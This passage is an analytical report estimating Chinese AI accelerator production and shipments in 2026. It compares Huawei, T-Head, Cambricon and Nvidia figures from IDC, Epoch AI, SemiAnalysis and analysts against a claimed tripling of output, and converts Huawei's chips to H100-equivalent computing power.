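SemiAnalysis's forecast applied only if there was no smuggling, so a fair test excludes smuggled memory from Epoch AI's estimate. That leaves 1.27 million chips (750,000 950PRs, 280,000 910Cs and 240,000 950DTs), compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 800,000 for Huawei's 2025 output. On these estimates, Huawei's output rises in 2026 even without smuggling, and SemiAnalysis was wrong about the number of units.

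The 950PR accounts for the error. Without that chip or smuggled memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 520,000 chips, about a third fewer than in 2025. That is still well above SemiAnalysis's estimate of 250,000 to 300,000, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the foreign stockpile was left. Even with smuggled memory, Epoch AI's estimate for chips with HBM is 750,000, slightly below the 2025 total.

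SemiAnalysis was therefore right that HBM was scarce, but too quick to dismiss chips without it. Its technical objection still has some force. The 950PR is a poor substitute for a 910C in decode, so an operator that buys 950PRs for prefill still needs chips with faster memory to generate answers. If Chinese factories supplied no usable HBM in 2026, the other sources in Epoch AI's estimate would still support 1.26 million chips, but about three in five would be 950PRs.

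## How many chips were shipped in 2026

There is no official count of the AI chips that Chinese factories finish. The closest substitute is from IDC, a market research firm, which estimates how many accelerators each vendor ships to customers in China. Reuters saw IDC's reports for 2025 and the first half of 2026, and other outlets repeated the numbers. The first-half count was still the latest in use on 26 November, when 金证研's industry overview, *AI芯片行业* (2026), relied on it.

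### The 2025 baseline

Vendors shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of them. Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin 116,000 each. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million, and its American rival AMD about 4% of the total.

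Tripling the Chinese vendors' shipments would mean:

**3 × 1,650,000 = 4,950,000 cards**

That is almost a million more than all vendors together, Nvidia included, sold in China in 2025.

IDC's sales figures are only a proxy for China's output. They exclude exports and include chips made with TSMC dies from Huawei's stockpile, so production inside China could grow faster than these sales.

Unsold stock is probably a smaller problem. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September 2026 that the company was supplying as many chips as it could make, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). If so, Huawei had little reason to hold back finished chips.

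IDC's 2025 figure for Huawei is close to Epoch AI's estimate and SemiAnalysis's forecast, but its figure for Cambricon is well below the 142,000 chips Cambricon had expected to make.

### January to June 2026

Reuters published IDC's first-half figures on 13 October. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon, another Chinese designer, 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than in the first half of 2025.

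虎嗅网 gives the market total as 2.008 million. Nvidia's shipments would be 33.8% of that total and Huawei's just under 28.5%, which round to the published shares of 34% and 28%.

The table compares these figures with 2025. The last column shows twice the first-half 2026 figure divided by the full-year 2025 figure. The 2026 figures for Cambricon and Kunlunxin are approximate because they are calculated from rounded market shares.

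| Vendor | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Annual pace relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 1.4 times |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 133,000 | 1.0 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 1.7 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | about 80,000 | 1.4 |
| All others except Nvidia | about 490,000 | about 445,000 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 | 0.6 |

The figure of 133,000 for T-Head comes from *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), by a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter who saw the IDC data. At that pace, T-Head would sell no more cards in 2026 than in 2025. Cambricon grew faster, but it would have to ship about 400,000 chips in the second half, four times as many as in the first, to reach its reported target of 500,000.

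The "all others" row includes AMD, and none of the reports gives AMD's first-half shipments. Subtracting Nvidia from the market therefore gives only an upper limit for Chinese vendors:

**2,008,000 − 678,000 = 1,330,000 cards**

The lower limit is about 1 million, which is the sum of shipments from Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, plus the 50,000 or more that Southern Metropolis Daily reports for the designer Moore Threads. 金证研 puts the domestic share at about 64%, which would be 1.29 million cards, but does not name a source.

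The secondhand reports are also slightly inconsistent. IDC divides the market into graphics processors (GPUs), which are flexible and include Nvidia's chips, and more specialised designs such as Huawei's Ascend. 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made about 95% of the 1.016 million non-GPU chips, or 965,000, but the four companies' individual figures add up to about 885,000. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with a tripling.

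### What a tripling would require

At the upper limit, Chinese vendors were selling at an annual pace of 2.66 million cards, 1.6 times their 2025 total. To reach 4.95 million, they would have to sell another 3.62 million between July and December, 2.7 times as many as in the first six months.

Doubling the first half probably understates the year, because Chinese vendors are still growing. IDC's growth rates allow a more generous estimate. Nvidia's 44% fall implies that it shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half of 2025. GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 and non-GPU shipments rose by nearly 80%, so the whole market was about 1.90 million a year earlier. The rest can be found by subtraction:

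| Period | Cards from all vendors except Nvidia |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 690,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 1.11 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.33 million |

Sales by Nvidia's competitors thus rose to about 1.9 times their level a year earlier. If that growth rate holds for the rest of 2026, these companies will sell about 3.5 million cards over the year, including AMD's, which would still be almost 1.5 million short.

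By the same calculation, sales growth slowed from about 60% between the two halves of 2025 to about 20% in the first half of 2026. Huawei's growth also slowed, with its half-yearly sales rising from just over 300,000 chips to about 500,000 and then 572,000. Much of the year-on-year increase had therefore happened by the end of 2025, before SMIC's planned doubling or the new Huawei plants could have contributed much.

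Market share exaggerates the change further. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half the market, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described forecasts of further gains. But Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while all other vendors combined sold about 640,000 more, and the total market grew by about 5%. Under those conditions, a vendor's share can rise quickly with a fairly modest increase in its own production.

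IDC also expects the whole Chinese market to grow by 19% in 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). The source is weak because it is an investment firm's web page. If the figure is right, total sales would be about 4.76 million cards, less than Chinese vendors alone would need for a tripling. Even if Chinese vendors made every sale in the second half, they would finish the year at about 4.1 million.

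### Forecasts for the full year

Analysts who forecast the whole of 2026 arrive at higher growth rates than the first-half pace, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's first half, doubled | All vendors' sales in China except Nvidia's; Chinese vendors only in 2025 | 1.65 million | 2.66 million at most | 1.6 times |
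| Epoch AI | Huawei's production of Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 1.9 |
| DIGITIMES | High-end accelerators | about 900,000, implied by its growth rate | 2.123 million | 2.4 |

DIGITIMES forecasts growth of 136% from a base little more than half the size of IDC's. A narrower category can grow faster than the whole market when vendors replace old models. If a designer switches from selling 100,000 small chips to selling 100,000 large ones, its high-end shipments rise by 100,000 while its total stays the same. DIGITIMES's growth rate is the closest of the three to a tripling, but it reflects a change in the kind of chip sold as well as an increase in number.

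Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei and counts chips when they are produced, before they are sold. Its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The two figures are only partly independent, because Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 950PRs, a number that comes from Huawei's own shipment plans.

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of 2026, 1.6 times as many as in the first. That is plausible because it managed a similar increase between the two halves of 2025, although it had more inherited stock to draw on then. Much of the planned increase depends on the 950DT, and 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei does not expect to supply systems using that chip in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027.

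虎嗅网 cites a manufacturing-based estimate from an unnamed institution, which puts 2026 demand for Chinese AI chips at about 4.2 million and supply from SMIC's N+2 process at about 2.6 million. The institution assigns about 43% of that capacity to Huawei under a five-year contract and 9% to 11% to Cambricon. The supply figure is close to IDC's first-half pace, but it excludes the newer N+3 process that SMIC uses for the 950PR. It is also unclear whether the institution counted dies or finished chips.

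Morgan Stanley expects the large increase to come in 2027. In a note of 8 October reported by Southern Metropolis Daily, the bank forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 4.8 million AI chips that year, when it expects more advanced processor capacity and domestic HBM. That is 2.9 times IDC's figure for 2025. The bank put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025, 45% in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

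### Orders, revenue and Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

Chinese vendors could have sold far more chips than they delivered. 虎嗅网 cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that domestic demand for computing power exceeded supply more than tenfold, with some deliveries scheduled over a year ahead. The tenfold figure is much higher than the gap between 4.2 million and 2.6 million chips, and may include requests that customers could not have paid for. Alibaba and Tencent had together reserved more than 450,000 950PRs for over 47.5 billion yuan, or about 105,000 yuan per chip. Those reservations equal 60% of the number Huawei reportedly planned to ship in 2026. They show that Huawei has buyers, but not whether it has made the chips.

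Installed systems are better evidence. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, each of which links up to 384 chips. If all of them were full, they would contain more than 384,000 910Cs, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had made 610,000 by the end of 2025.

Revenue is harder to convert into chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March that T-Head's annualised revenue had reached something on the order of 10 billion yuan. T-Head was selling cards at a rate of 266,000 a year in the first half, which implies roughly 38,000 yuan per card, about a third of the price of a 950PR. The revenue figure is very rough, and sales within Alibaba may distort it, but the price gap suggests that IDC's "cards" range from modest chips to expensive ones.

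At Baidu, revenue from renting out GPU computing rose 283% in the second quarter, while Kunlunxin's sales were running at only about 1.4 times their 2025 level. A cloud company can earn more by renting out chips it already owns or by using chips from other suppliers. Rising prices can also increase a chip vendor's revenue without any increase in output, so revenue growth of 200% in 2026 would not mean that a company had tripled its output.

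Xu said in mid-September that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Huawei's Ascend "should" already be ahead on the sales Huawei could count, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. However, IDC's first-half data show Nvidia leading by 106,000 cards.

Xu may have been counting later months or fewer Nvidia products. Huawei's shipments were rising and Nvidia's were falling, so Huawei could have moved ahead over the summer. Nvidia's most advanced chips cannot legally enter China, and IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% share or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If about one in six of the Nvidia cards that IDC counted had reached China through channels Huawei could not see, Ascend would have led on Huawei's count. Neither explanation can be checked until IDC publishes its second-half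 figures.

### Computing power

Epoch AI converts Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's eight-bit (FP8) speed by the H100's. The older 910C has no FP8 circuits, so Epoch AI compares its sixteen-bit speed with the H100's.

On this measure, an Ascend 950 equals about 0.505 of an H100. Epoch AI's total then implies about 0.79 for the 910C. The 950 is newer but scores lower, partly because its dies are smaller.

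Epoch AI does not publish a matching figure for 2025, but the same values allow a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that Huawei's 800,000 chips that year consisted of 610,000 910Cs and 190,000 910Bs, and it counts each single-die 910B as half a 910C.

| Year | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 610,000 × 0.79 + 190,000 × 0.39 | about 556,000 |
| 2026 | 430,000 × 0.79 + 1,070,000 × 0.505 | about 880,000 |

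Huawei's computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.9 for the number of chips. If the 240,000 950DTs that need Chinese HBM did not arrive in 2026, the factor for computing power would fall to about 1.4.

The comparison is most favourable to Huawei for customers who run models in FP8. A 910C has to process such a model at its sixteen-bit speed, about 780 trillion operations a second, while a 950 can perform 1,000 trillion. Adding up the chips' speeds on that basis gives growth of about 2.6 times, which falls short of tripling even with Epoch AI's full 1.5 million chips.

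Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share would be at most 6%. The practical gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's more mature software lets customers use more of each chip's theoretical speed.
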